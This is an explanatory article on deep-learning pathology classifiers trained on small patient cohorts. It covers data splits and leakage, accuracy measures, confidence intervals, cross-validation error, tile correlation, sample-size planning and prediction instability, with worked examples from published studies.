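# Deep-learning classifiers trained on very small patient cohorts in clinical pathology: sample size, class imbalance and external testing

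## What is a pathology classifier, and how is it tested?

A pathology classifier is a neural network that takes images of tissue or cells and assigns a diagnosis. Many research groups train one on a few dozen patients from a single hospital and report high accuracy, but the same model often does worse at another hospital.

Collagen VI-related muscular dystrophies, a group of rare inherited muscle diseases, are a typical case. Specialists diagnose them partly by looking for a disordered collagen network in microscope images of skin cells grown from the patient. Bazaga, Roldán and colleagues (2019), in *A Convolutional Neural Network for the Automatic Diagnosis of Collagen VI*, trained and tested a network on 276 such images and reported 95% accuracy. Brull, Aguti and colleagues (2025), in *Training Together, Diagnosing Better*, tested the model on images from the US National Institutes of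 Health (NIH) and reported 73.5% accuracy.

### From slide to diagnosis

Technicians preserve a piece of tissue, embed it in wax, cut it into sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stain them, because unstained tissue is nearly transparent. The routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), turns cell nuclei blue and most of the rest pink. Immunohistochemistry uses an antibody to colour one chosen protein. Yoo, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Mechanosensitive TRPV4 immunohistochemistry improves deep learning‐based classification of ductal carcinoma in situ*. They wanted to know whether staining for a protein called TRPV4 would help a network grade ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which is breast cancer still confined to the milk ducts. Their cohort, the group of patients whose samples they used, had 69 patients from the University of Virginia for development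 and 39 from George Washington University for the final test.

A scanner then photographs the slide to produce a whole-slide image, in this study at about a quarter of a micrometre per pixel. Scanners differ in lighting, resolution and image compression, so two hospitals can produce visibly different images of the same kind of tissue. Virginia and George Washington used scanners from different manufacturers.

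A whole-slide image does not fit into the memory of a graphics processor (*An Asynchronous Federated Learning Platform for Lung Adenocarcinoma Grading via Foundation Models*, 2026), so software removes the blank glass and cuts the rest into tiles, small squares a few hundred pixels wide. In *From Patches to Patients*, Boutaj, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) counted an average of about 9,900 tiles per slide across 19 public datasets. Yoo and colleagues had fewer because three pathologists first outlined the ducts and the software cut tiles only from those outlines. The 108 patients yielded 24,248 tiles, each 299 pixels wide, or roughly 75 micrometres of tissue.

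The network turns each tile into a list of numbers describing its colours, textures and shapes, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for each diagnosis. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software compares the network's output for a batch of tiles with the pathologists' labels, computes an error (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times.

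Clinicians need a result for each slide or patient, so the tile outputs must be pooled. Bazaga and colleagues took a majority vote among the 256 tiles of each image. Their network classified 95% of test tiles correctly, and the vote classified every test image correctly because the correct tiles outnumbered the wrong ones in each. Yoo and colleagues averaged the tile probabilities and chose the diagnosis with the highest average. On the George Washington patients, pooling raised the scores with the TRPV4 stain but lowered them slightly with H&E. Pooling removes errors scattered at random, but it cannot help when most of a patient's tiles are wrong in the same way.

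A yes-or-no diagnosis also requires a threshold, the score above which the model's output counts as positive. Choosing it is as much a medical decision as a statistical one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient with cancer needs.

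Outlining ducts by hand is slow, and hospital archives usually hold only a diagnosis for the slide as a whole. Weakly supervised learning trains on these slide-level labels alone. In its usual form, multiple instance learning, a slide is a bag of tiles with one label, and the individual tiles have none (*ReaMIL*, 2026). The standard way to pool the bag is attention, in which a small extra network gives each tile a weight and the weights add up to one. The slide's description is the weighted average z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ, where h is the list of numbers for a tile and a is its weight. Only the error on the slide's label drives the training, so the model has to learn to find the diseased area and classify it at once. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works on BRACS, a public set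 of 547 breast slides, each labelled by its most severe lesion. Of the slides on which experts had marked atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth that falls short of cancer, only 39% had that label; the others were labelled with a more severe lesion. In slides labelled as atypical, the lesion covered a median of 0.17% of the slide, and in 60–73% of them none of the 16 tiles with the highest weights lay inside it.

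Developers now almost always adapt a network that has already learned general visual features from a large image collection, rather than train one from random weights. For years that collection was ImageNet, which has more than 14 million labelled pictures, mostly of everyday things. Yoo and colleagues started from two ImageNet networks. They first trained only a new final part on their breast tiles, then also made small adjustments to the upper layers. The newer starting point is a foundation model, a network pretrained on very many images and reused for specific tasks. In pathology these models learn from histology tiles, mostly without diagnostic labels; UNI2, one of the best known, used tiles from more than 350,000 slides. Developers usually leave the foundation model's weights frozen and train only the pooling step and the last layer, so the result depends largely on the quality of the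 frozen part. Boutaj and colleagues ranked 19 foundation models by their scores on single tiles and again by their scores on 42 slide-level tasks. The rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.93 with simple averaging as the pooling step and 0.81 with attention pooling.

### Training, tuning and test data

A network with millions of weights can fit its training patients very closely, including chance patterns in their staining or anatomy that do not hold for other patients. This is called overfitting. Because of it, accuracy on the training patients is no evidence of generalisation, meaning performance on patients the model was not trained on.

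Developers therefore divide their data into three parts. They fit the model's weights to the training data. They use the tuning data for choices that training does not make, such as when to stop, which network to use or how strongly to distort the training images for variety. The test data should play no role until the model is final, and Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, hold that developers may use them only once. If a team checks the test score, changes the model and checks again, it has begun to fit the model to the test data. Any such route by which information about the test patients reaches the model or its designers is called data leakage. Bazaga and colleagues describe a separate set for monitoring training, but they also report that they continued training as long as the test score improved, so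 the test images helped determine when training stopped.

López-Córdova, Vega-Huerta and colleagues (2026) used the three-way split in *Ensemble based in transfer learning for cytological classification in pleural fluid*. They divided 1,292 images of cells in fluid from around the lungs into 775 for training, 129 for tuning and 388 for testing. They call the tuning images the validation set, the usual term in machine learning, and used them to decide how many altered copies of the training images to add.

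In medicine, by contrast, "validation" means testing a model after all the choices about it have been made, and Van Calster and colleagues stress that internal validation does not include selecting the model. A doctor who reads that a network reached 95% "on the validation set" may therefore mistake a tuning score for a test result. In *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, Tejani and Klontzas (2024) discourage the word and recommend "internal testing" and "external testing" instead.

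With a small cohort, a three-way split leaves very few patients in the test set. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the same patients. Yoo and colleagues sorted the Virginia patients into three groups, or folds, keeping all of a patient's tiles in one fold. They trained on two folds and scored the third, rotated until each fold had been scored once, and reported the average and spread of the three scores. They also used the score on each of these folds to decide when to stop training, which makes the cross-validated figures somewhat favourable. Chouvarda, Colantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, asked 49 researchers what they do with fewer than 200 patients. Cross-validation was the most common answer among the 30 technical researchers (53%), and a single split was the most common among the 19 clinical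 researchers (42%).

An internal test uses held-out patients from the same source as the training patients, so they share its laboratory, scanner and diagnostic habits. An external test runs the finished model on patients from another source, such as a different hospital. Scores can be much lower on external tests. López-Córdova and colleagues' best model correctly classified 96.2% of the local test images and 89.6% of images from a public collection. Yoo and colleagues measured macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives each diagnosis equal weight. Their H&E models scored about 0.60 in Virginia and 0.43–0.44 at George Washington. The TRPV4 models lost much less, going from about 0.75 to 0.68–0.72. In Chouvarda and colleagues' survey, 37% of the clinical researchers said that they never perform an external test. The conclusions an external test can support depend on how the other hospital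 differs from the first.

### Measures of performance

Suppose that a classifier gives a yes-or-no answer for 40 test patients, 10 of whom have the disease. The counts here are invented.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Model negative | 2 | 27 | 29 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, so flagging 8 of 10 gives 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves unflagged, so leaving 27 of 30 unflagged gives 90%. Both are calculated from the true diagnosis, which a doctor at the microscope does not yet have. Positive predictive value (also called precision) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, in this case 8 of 11, or 73%. It would be lower in a population where the disease is rarer, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

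Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 35 of 40, or 87.5%. A model that labeled everyone healthy would have an accuracy of 75%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the errors, here 16 / (16 + 3 + 2) = 0.76. It ignores the 27 patients who were correctly not flagged. If "healthy" is treated as the positive class instead, the same table gives an F1 of 54/59, or 0.92. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, here 0.84. Van Calster and colleagues advise against F1 for medical models, partly because it ignores true negatives and partly because a model with correct probabilities can score lower than one with wrong probabilities.

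These figures also change in large steps when the counts are small. One more missed patient would lower sensitivity from 80% to 70%, so such a result needs a confidence interval, a range of values for the true figure supported by the data.

Unlike the measures so far, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. With 10 diseased and 30 healthy patients, there are 300 pairs to compare. If the diseased patient has the higher score in 276 of them, the AUC is 0.92. The counts in the table are compatible with any AUC from 0.72 to 0.98, depending on how the patients' scores are ranked on either side of the threshold.

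Conversely, a good AUC is little evidence that a given threshold works. *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* reports tests of one skin-cancer model at two outside hospitals. In Helsinki the AUC was 0.95 and the accuracy 90%, while at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands the AUC was lower (0.92) but the accuracy higher (92%). The breast models of Hernandez and colleagues show the problem more clearly. Across three broad classes (benign, atypical, malignant), their AUC was 0.86–0.88 on BRACS and only slightly lower, 0.82–0.86, on slides from another hospital. But a threshold set on BRACS to pick out slides with lesions had a specificity of about 0.5 on BRACS and between 0.00 and 0.07 at the other hospital. It flagged nearly every benign slide there, because the benign slides as a group scored closer to the slides with lesions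 than they had on BRACS.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model in the example had given its 11 flagged patients an average risk of 95%, it would have been overconfident, since only 73% of them have the disease. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues tested the ADNEX model on 894 women and found an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities predicted. They add that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

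### Why cohorts stay small

Some diseases have few patients, so even after combining collections from the NIH and University College London, Brull and colleagues had only 331 images from 90 patients. *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* describes the datasets in its field as small, imbalanced and heterogeneous, which can make a model look better than it is. Cohorts can also be small for more common cancers when a study needs molecular tests as well as slides. A review, *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Pathology for Molecular Classification of Endometrial Cancer*, lists cohorts of 95, 114 and 136 patients. It also notes that thousands of tiles from one patient do not add independent cases, so the 24,248 tiles of Yoo and colleagues still represent 108 patients.

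Labeling slides takes specialists' time, and often several specialists must label the same slide. Homeyer and colleagues recommend that observers from different hospitals label test images, because pathologists disagree with one another. They disagree most on the cases where help would be most useful. Hernandez and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists matched the reference diagnosis about half the time for atypical breast lesions, compared with more than nine times in ten for invasive cancer. Excluding contentious cases makes the labels more consistent but the cohort smaller. Yoo and colleagues, for example, dropped the regions on which their pathologists reached no majority, and left out all intermediate-grade DCIS because experts agree on it so poorly.

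New stains also limit the data available. An archive may hold thousands of H&E slides but none stained with the new antibody, so someone has to cut and stain fresh sections from whatever tissue remains. Of the 69 Virginia patients, 62 had a usable H&E slide and 51 had a usable TRPV4 slide. Each model took 6 to 17 minutes to train on a single graphics card, so computing was not an obstacle.

Privacy law prevents hospitals from simply pooling their data. Brull and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and rules that require data to stay in a country, as well as the cost of moving the files. They instead used federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own images and sends only the updated weights to a central server. The jointly trained model did better than either hospital's own model. They tested it on 24 images, including four from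 London, where no more could be spared for testing.

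## How precisely can a few dozen patients measure accuracy?

A test on four images, like the London part of the muscular dystrophy test, can give only five accuracies: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. In larger tests the possible accuracies are closer together, but the result still depends on which patients happened to be in the test set.

Suppose that a finished model has a true accuracy p, meaning the share of all future patients of the same kind that it would classify correctly. Testing it on n patients is then like tossing a coin n times when the coin lands heads with probability p. If the patients are independent of one another, the number of correct answers follows the binomial distribution,

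P(k correct) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n patients come out right. The standard deviation of the observed accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model with a true accuracy of 90% and a test on 39 patients, that is 4.8 percentage points, so any score between about 81% and 99% would be unremarkable. A worse model can also be lucky. One that is right 80% of the time has about a 3% chance of getting at least 36 of the 39 right.

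### Three results from a small test

The external test of Yoo and colleagues' breast cancer model had 39 patients. Suppose a model classified 36 of 39 patients correctly, or 92% (the counts in this and the next two examples are invented). A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a procedure meant to enclose the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The percentage of tests in which the procedure actually does so is called its coverage.

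The textbook method, the Wald interval, puts the observed accuracy p̂ into the formula for the standard deviation and takes p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This gives 84% to 101%, and the upper limit is impossible. The Wilson interval instead collects every value of p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard deviations from the observed result. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

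With 36 of 39 patients classified correctly, the confidence interval for accuracy runs from 80% to 97%. It extends 12.6 points below the observed accuracy but only 5 points above it, because the observed accuracy is close to 100% and the true value has more room to be lower than higher. The model would make one error in every five patients at the lower end of the interval and one in 37 at the upper end.

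André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared methods for calculating confidence intervals on 12 medical classification tasks, mostly scans, endoscopy and photographs of skin or eyes, with 19 trained models for each. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs, treated it as the truth, drew 10,000 artificial test sets from it and counted how often each interval contained the true value (its coverage). For accuracy with 10 cases, the Wilson interval had coverage close to 95%, while two versions of the bootstrap, which resamples the test cases with replacement, had 91% and 88%. The Wald interval did badly. Wilson's advantage over the bootstrap mattered only below about 25 cases. Even a reliable interval was typically about 50 percentage points wide at 10 cases.

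As a second example, suppose that the test included eight cancers and the model found all of them, for a sensitivity of 100%. The Wald interval shrinks to a single point, 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The lower limit of the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is the true sensitivity p at which the model would have only a 2.5% chance of finding all eight. Solving p⁸ = 0.025 gives p = 0.025^(1/8) = 0.63, so the result is still compatible with a model that misses more than a third of cancers. The Wilson lower limit is 68%. André and colleagues found that the exact method is conservative, meaning that its 95% intervals contain the true value more than 95% of the time.

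Perfect scores on tiny groups are common when a test covers several diagnoses. *Application of a convolutional neural network for automatic cytological diagnosis* reports a test on 28 slides of canine tumours, four for each of seven tumour types. The model classified 26 slides correctly (92.9%, Wilson interval 77% to 98%). It got all four slides right for five types, but the exact lower confidence limit for four out of four is 40%.

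The third example is an AUC of 0.90 from 10 diseased and 29 healthy patients. The 290 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient are not 290 independent observations, since each diseased patient appears in 29 pairs and each healthy patient in 10. In 1982 Hanley and McNeil published an approximate standard error that allows for this. For an AUC of A, with n₁ diseased and n₀ healthy patients, it is

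SE = √{A(1 − A) × [1 + (n₁ − 1)(1 − A)/(2 − A) + (n₀ − 1)A/(1 + A)] / (n₁n₀)}.

Here A(1 − A) is 0.09 and the bracketed term is 1 + 9 × 0.091 + 28 × 0.474 = 15.1, so the standard error is √(0.09 × 15.1/290) = 0.068.

The size of the smaller group limits the precision of the estimate. If the study had 290 healthy patients instead of 29, the standard error would fall only from 0.068 to 0.066. Ten more diseased patients would reduce it to 0.050.

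Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.90 gives an interval from 0.77 to 1.03, which again exceeds the maximum of 1. *Resolving power (2023)* compared symmetric intervals of this kind with simulated ones and found that the symmetric ones fit worse as the AUC rises. A common remedy is to calculate the interval for ln(A/(1 − A)), which has no upper limit, and convert the ends back. Here that gives 0.67 to 0.98, which covers everything from a weak model to a nearly perfect one. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies (2022)* tested this transformation with a different variance estimate and found coverage close to 95% in studies with as few as 63 patients.

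With 10 diseased patients, even this interval may be too narrow. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (2018)* notes that the Hanley–McNeil formula underestimates the variance and proposes dividing by (n₁ − 1)(n₀ − 1) instead of n₁n₀, which would raise the standard error here to 0.073. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves (2009)* found a similar problem in credit risk, where nominal 95% intervals for the AUC covered the true value less than 95% of the time when 15 or fewer borrowers defaulted.

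### Cross-validation with about a hundred samples

Cross-validation tests every patient once, so a team with 100 patients might expect it to be as precise as a test on 100 patients. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) examines the precision of cross-validation in brain imaging, where classifiers predict a diagnosis, or what a person is looking at, from a scan. Its error ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they are somewhat narrower than 95% intervals.

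A simple model treats each prediction as an independent toss of a weighted coin. If the true accuracy is 75%, binomial noise alone spreads the observed accuracy from 68% to 82% with 100 samples, and from 60% to 87% with 30.

The errors were larger on real brain data. In an earlier study, Varoquaux and other colleagues split each of many datasets into two equal parts, cross-validated a classifier on one part and compared the result with its accuracy on the other. The cross-validated figure was off by at least 10 points in each direction. Scans from the same person or taken close together in time resemble each other, so 100 scans contain less information than 100 coin tosses.

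Varoquaux also looked at a public Kaggle contest in which teams predicted schizophrenia from brain scans. The organisers used 86 of the 144 subjects for training, 30 for a public test set and 28 for a private one. Each entry therefore had two scores from the same model on similar subjects, and the two differed by around ±15 points. Varoquaux attributes about half of this difference to each score, since both contain error. If the two errors are independent, dividing by √2 is more accurate, which gives an error of about ±11 points per score.

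Neither of these comparisons includes the true accuracy, so he also ran a simulation in which he could measure it. He drew samples from two groups, with the overlap set so that a simple classifier would be right 75% of the time. He cross-validated the classifier, then scored it on 10,000 new samples. He repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size and for two kinds of cross-validation. Leave-one-out tests each sample in turn, using a classifier trained on all the others. The other method makes 50 random splits, each with 20% of the samples for testing. The table compares the actual error of the cross-validated accuracy, in percentage points, with the error a researcher would calculate from the spread of scores across folds.

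| Samples | Leave-one-out, actual error | Leave-one-out, from fold spread | 50 splits, actual error | 50 splits, from fold spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18.9 | ±13.8 | ±15.3 | ±3.4 |
| 100 | ±10.3 | ±7.4 | ±8.1 | ±2.0 |
| 300 | ±5.9 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 | ±0.6 |

The standard error calculated from the fold scores is 0.73 times its correct size for leave-one-out and 0.26 times for the 50 splits. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds, which wrongly assumes that the folds are independent. With 100 samples, 50 splits produce 1,000 test predictions, but each sample supplies about ten of them, and the models that make them learned from largely the same data. More splits shrink the calculated error without adding any patients. A spread across three folds, such as the one Yoo and colleagues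 give, therefore shows how much the fold scores differ but is a poor guide to how far their average may be from the true value.

To check whether unstable training caused the errors, Varoquaux repeated the simulation with a classifier that had the best possible decision rule from the start and learned nothing from the data. The errors were similar, so most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of test samples, and a better training method would not remove it.

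Errors this large also affect which results get published. Varoquaux collected 642 brain-imaging studies with a median of 89 samples and found that reported accuracy tended to fall as sample size rose. He suggests that accuracy estimates from small studies vary widely and that journals mostly publish those that are high by chance. Another explanation he considers is that larger cohorts are more varied and therefore harder to classify, and the data cannot fully separate the two. When the margin of error is wide, an analysis chosen from many can also look good by chance, as he showed by running many analyses on scrambled labels.

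Varoquaux later helped to qualify the pessimism about repeated splits. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, asked how much larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of many random splits. If σ² is the variance of the score from one split and τ the covariance between the scores of two splits, the variance of the average over K splits is

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K.

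The first term shrinks to zero as K grows, but the second does not, because all the splits draw on the same limited data. A standard approximation sets τ to σ² times the share of data used for testing. If that share is 20%, 20 splits should be about as precise as one split with four times as much test data. On real data, including histology images, Eve and colleagues found gains equivalent to up to about 11 times as much test data.

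This helps a laboratory compare training methods but is less useful to a hospital. Repeated splits estimate the average performance of the models a procedure would produce from training sets of a given size, while a hospital would install one particular model. The gain that Eve and colleagues measure also leaves out the differences between those models. Repeated splitting does not correct the fold-spread formula either, which gives its most reassuring results when there are many splits.

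### Why thousands of tiles do not make up for few patients

The report on canine tumours describes its slide-level results as based on thousands of "independent tile-level predictions", with a median of 9,358 tiles per slide. But tiles from one slide share the same patient, tumour, staining batch and scan. If the model misreads one tile because the stain is unusually dark, it will probably misread neighbouring tiles too.

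Statisticians measure this with the intra-class correlation ρ, which is 0 if tiles from the same patient are no more alike than tiles from different patients and 1 if they are identical. For tile accuracy, the quantity that matters is whether the model classifies each tile correctly. Suppose that each patient has m tiles, and that each tile's result has variance s². The variance of the patient's average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

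[m × s² + m(m − 1) × ρs²] / m² = (s²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the tiles were independent, the variance of their mean would be s²/m. Correlation between tiles multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of tiles by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Researchers use the same formula whenever they take several measurements from each patient. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* applies it to a trial of electrode placement in the brain, with about 10 electrodes per patient and a ρ of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which raises the number of electrodes needed per group from 32 to 90.

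Pathology has far more measurements per patient. With 62 patients, the number in Yoo and colleagues' Virginia cohort with a usable H&E slide, 9,623 tiles come to about 155 per patient. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 154 × 0.3, or about 47, and the effective sample size is 9,623/47, or about 200 tiles. At a tile accuracy of 90%, treating the tiles as independent would give a margin of ±0.6 points, but the correct margin is about ±4 points.

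Cutting more tiles from the same slides would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of patients divided by ρ, here 62/0.3 = 207. The 0.3 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. With ρ of 0.1, the effective sample would be about 590. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if all members of a cluster are identical, there is no benefit in measuring more than one, in which case the effective sample here would be 62.

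An effective sample of 200 applies only to accuracy on tiles. Once the software has pooled the tiles, it gives one answer per patient, or 62 in total, each right or wrong. More tiles per patient can make each answer better but do not add answers, so the interval for patient-level accuracy should use n = 62. André and colleagues assumed in their experiments that every test case was independent, and they warn that ignoring the fact that several images come from one patient generally makes intervals too narrow.

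### How large must a test be?

Most guidance concerns external tests. The best-known rule of thumb is to include at least 100 events and 100 non-events, which for a diagnostic model are patients with and without the disease. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, trace it to several earlier studies. One based the figure on having an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in AUC. Another resampled large datasets and recommended at least 100 events and preferably 200. Pavlou and colleagues also cite a review in which just under half of published external tests had fewer than 100 events.

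Calibration curves, which plot observed frequencies against predicted risks, need more patients, and the usual advice is 200 events and 200 non-events. To show why, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, took a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed that its probabilities were exactly right, and simulated 100 external tests of 100 patients each, with about 43 events per test. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the curves showed observed risks from 0 to about 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, they ranged from about 60% to 100%. A team running only one of these tests could easily have concluded that the model was badly calibrated.

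Riley and colleagues nevertheless argue against relying on such rules. Precision depends on the number of events and on other factors, such as how the model's predictions are distributed, so a fixed rule can lead to a test that is too small or waste money on one that is too large. They recommend that researchers choose the precision they need for each measure, calculate a sample size for each, and use the largest.

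Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2024), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, add formulas for measures that depend on a threshold. For sensitivity, the number of patients is

N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (φ × SE²),

where φ is the prevalence, the share of test patients who have the disease, and SE is the target standard error. Suppose that a team expects a sensitivity of 0.90 and wants to know it to within ±0.05. The standard error must be 0.05/1.96 = 0.0255, so the test needs 0.09/0.0255², or about 139 cancers. If 20% of patients have cancer, that means about 690 patients. At a prevalence of 5% it means about 2,770. Accepting a margin of ±0.10 would cut the number of cancers to 35, because halving the precision divides the sample by four.

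The precision a few dozen patients can give depends on the accuracy measure. For an AUC of 0.90 at 20% prevalence, the formula that Riley and colleagues use gives about 246 patients, 49 of them diseased, for a confidence interval 0.1 wide. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* sets a stricter aim and calculates that, if the true AUC is 0.90, a study needs 412 patients, half of them diseased, to have an 80% chance that the lower limit of its interval will be above 0.85. In Whittle and colleagues' examples, estimating the calibration slope, which measures whether predicted risks are too extreme or too moderate, took more patients than estimating any of the threshold measures.

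All of these calculations require a guess at the performance the test is meant to measure. If the true sensitivity is 0.80 instead of 0.90, the same ±0.05 margin requires 246 cancers instead of 139. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) replace the single guess with a range of plausible values. They simulate many future tests across that range and look for the sample size at which, for example, 90% of the tests are precise enough.

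They also question whether precision is always the right goal. A hospital may only need to know whether using the model is better than treating everyone or treating no one. In their covid-19 example, sample sizes based on the value of information for that decision were considerably smaller than those based on precise calibration. A test with eight cancers is still too small, but the 690 patients in the example above are the number needed for a particular margin, and a team could reasonably choose another.

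### How often do papers report the uncertainty?

The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI medical devices for approval, according to André and colleagues. Research papers rarely include them. *Confidence intervals uncovered*, by Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), covers all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or lesions in an image) from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing. More than half of those papers gave no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals.

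For 77 of the papers, a confidence interval for the best method could be reconstructed with a formula that predicts the missing standard deviation from the average score. The typical interval was 0.03 wide, three times the typical gap between the best method and the runner-up. In 64.9% of the papers, the runner-up's average lay inside the best method's interval. A small gap can still be real when the intervals overlap, because both methods are usually tested on the same images and a hard image lowers both scores.

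*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, added 126 classification papers from the same meeting. More than 80% of the papers claimed that a new method outperformed its rivals, but only 13% of the classification papers supported their conclusions with a significance test. The median classification test set had 500 images, and the median gain in accuracy was 0.01, which is five images in a test set of that size.

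When two models are tested on the same images, only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If model A alone is right on 25 of 500 images and model B alone on 20, A's accuracy is 0.01 higher, but a split of 25 to 20 could easily arise by chance, and there is about a 23% chance that B is at least as good. The 2025 study calculated this probability for the 43 classification papers that gave enough information. Papers do not report how often two models are right on the same images, so the researchers estimated this from other models and tasks, and their conclusion held when they varied the estimate. The probability that the claimed winner was no better than the runner-up exceeded 5% in 86% of the papers and 30% in 58%. (It cannot exceed 50%, since the winner did score higher.) They estimate that a test set would need at least 4,000 images, eight times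 the median size, to support a gain of 0.01.

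## How many patients does training need, and how far does pretraining reduce the number?

The sample-size calculations for test sets apply to a model that is already trained. The number of patients used for training affects both the model's accuracy and how much its predictions depend on which patients were in the training set.

### Why a network can fit any small cohort

Suppose that a network describes each of 40 patients by 1,024 numbers, the length of the description that UNI, the foundation model that preceded UNI2, gives a tile. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. To match the training labels exactly, the weights must satisfy one equation for each patient,

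w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄ = y,

where the x values describe the patient and y is 1 for diseased and −1 for healthy. There are 40 equations and 1,024 unknowns, so unless some patients' descriptions are exact combinations of others', infinitely many sets of weights solve them all. That would still be true if someone shuffled the labels at random. A network can therefore score 100% on its training patients even if the images contain no information about the diagnosis.

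Training a whole network adjusts even more weights, including those in the layers that produce the 1,024 numbers. Huang, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Dataset Size on 3D CNN Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Classification*, trained a network with 2,773,869 weights to detect bleeding in brain scans. They used at most 160 scans at a time, so the network had at least 17,000 weights per training scan. Many settings of the weights fit the training patients equally well but give different answers for new ones. The setting a network reaches depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples and the patients in the cohort.

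The number of weights is a poor guide to how badly a network will overfit. Alfasly, Alabtah and Tizhoosh (2025), in *Overfitting in Histopathology Model Training*, trained networks of many sizes on about 211,000 tiles of oesophageal cancer tissue. Eight versions of ResNet, a standard image network, had an F1 of 0.96–0.97 on the training tiles and 0.73–0.77 on tuning tiles from another hospital. The smallest and largest versions both scored 0.73 on the tuning tiles, and a plain six-layer network scored 0.75. The paper attributes the gap between training and tuning scores to overfitting, but some of it may reflect differences between the hospitals.

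### Two models, one patient

Two models of the same kind, trained on different cohorts of the same size from the same population, will usually give the same new patient different predicted risks. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) defines this difference as individual-level prediction instability. Accuracy and AUC do not reveal it, because two models can make the same number of errors on different patients.

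Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured the instability by training each model 100 times and comparing its predictions for 10,000 test patients. In one set of runs they drew new training patients each time, and in the other they changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. For each test patient they recorded the range that held the middle 95% of the predicted risks and calculated a flip rate, the share of pairs of models that put the patient on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. If 80 of the 100 models put a patient above the threshold and 20 put the patient below it, 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, for a flip rate of 32%.

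Miller and Blume simulated patients with five characteristics, three of which affected the outcome. Their models ranged from a logistic regression with 6 weights to a neural network with 33,841. With 500 training patients, every type of model had an average accuracy between 72.4% and 73.8%, so measuring accuracy would hardly distinguish them. But the neural networks' predictions for individual patients varied much more than those of logistic regression. Changing only the random seed changed the networks' predictions about as much as drawing a new training set. Predictions varied most for patients of intermediate risk, for whom a model's advice is most likely to matter. The neural networks were also less stable than logistic regression on records of heart attack patients.

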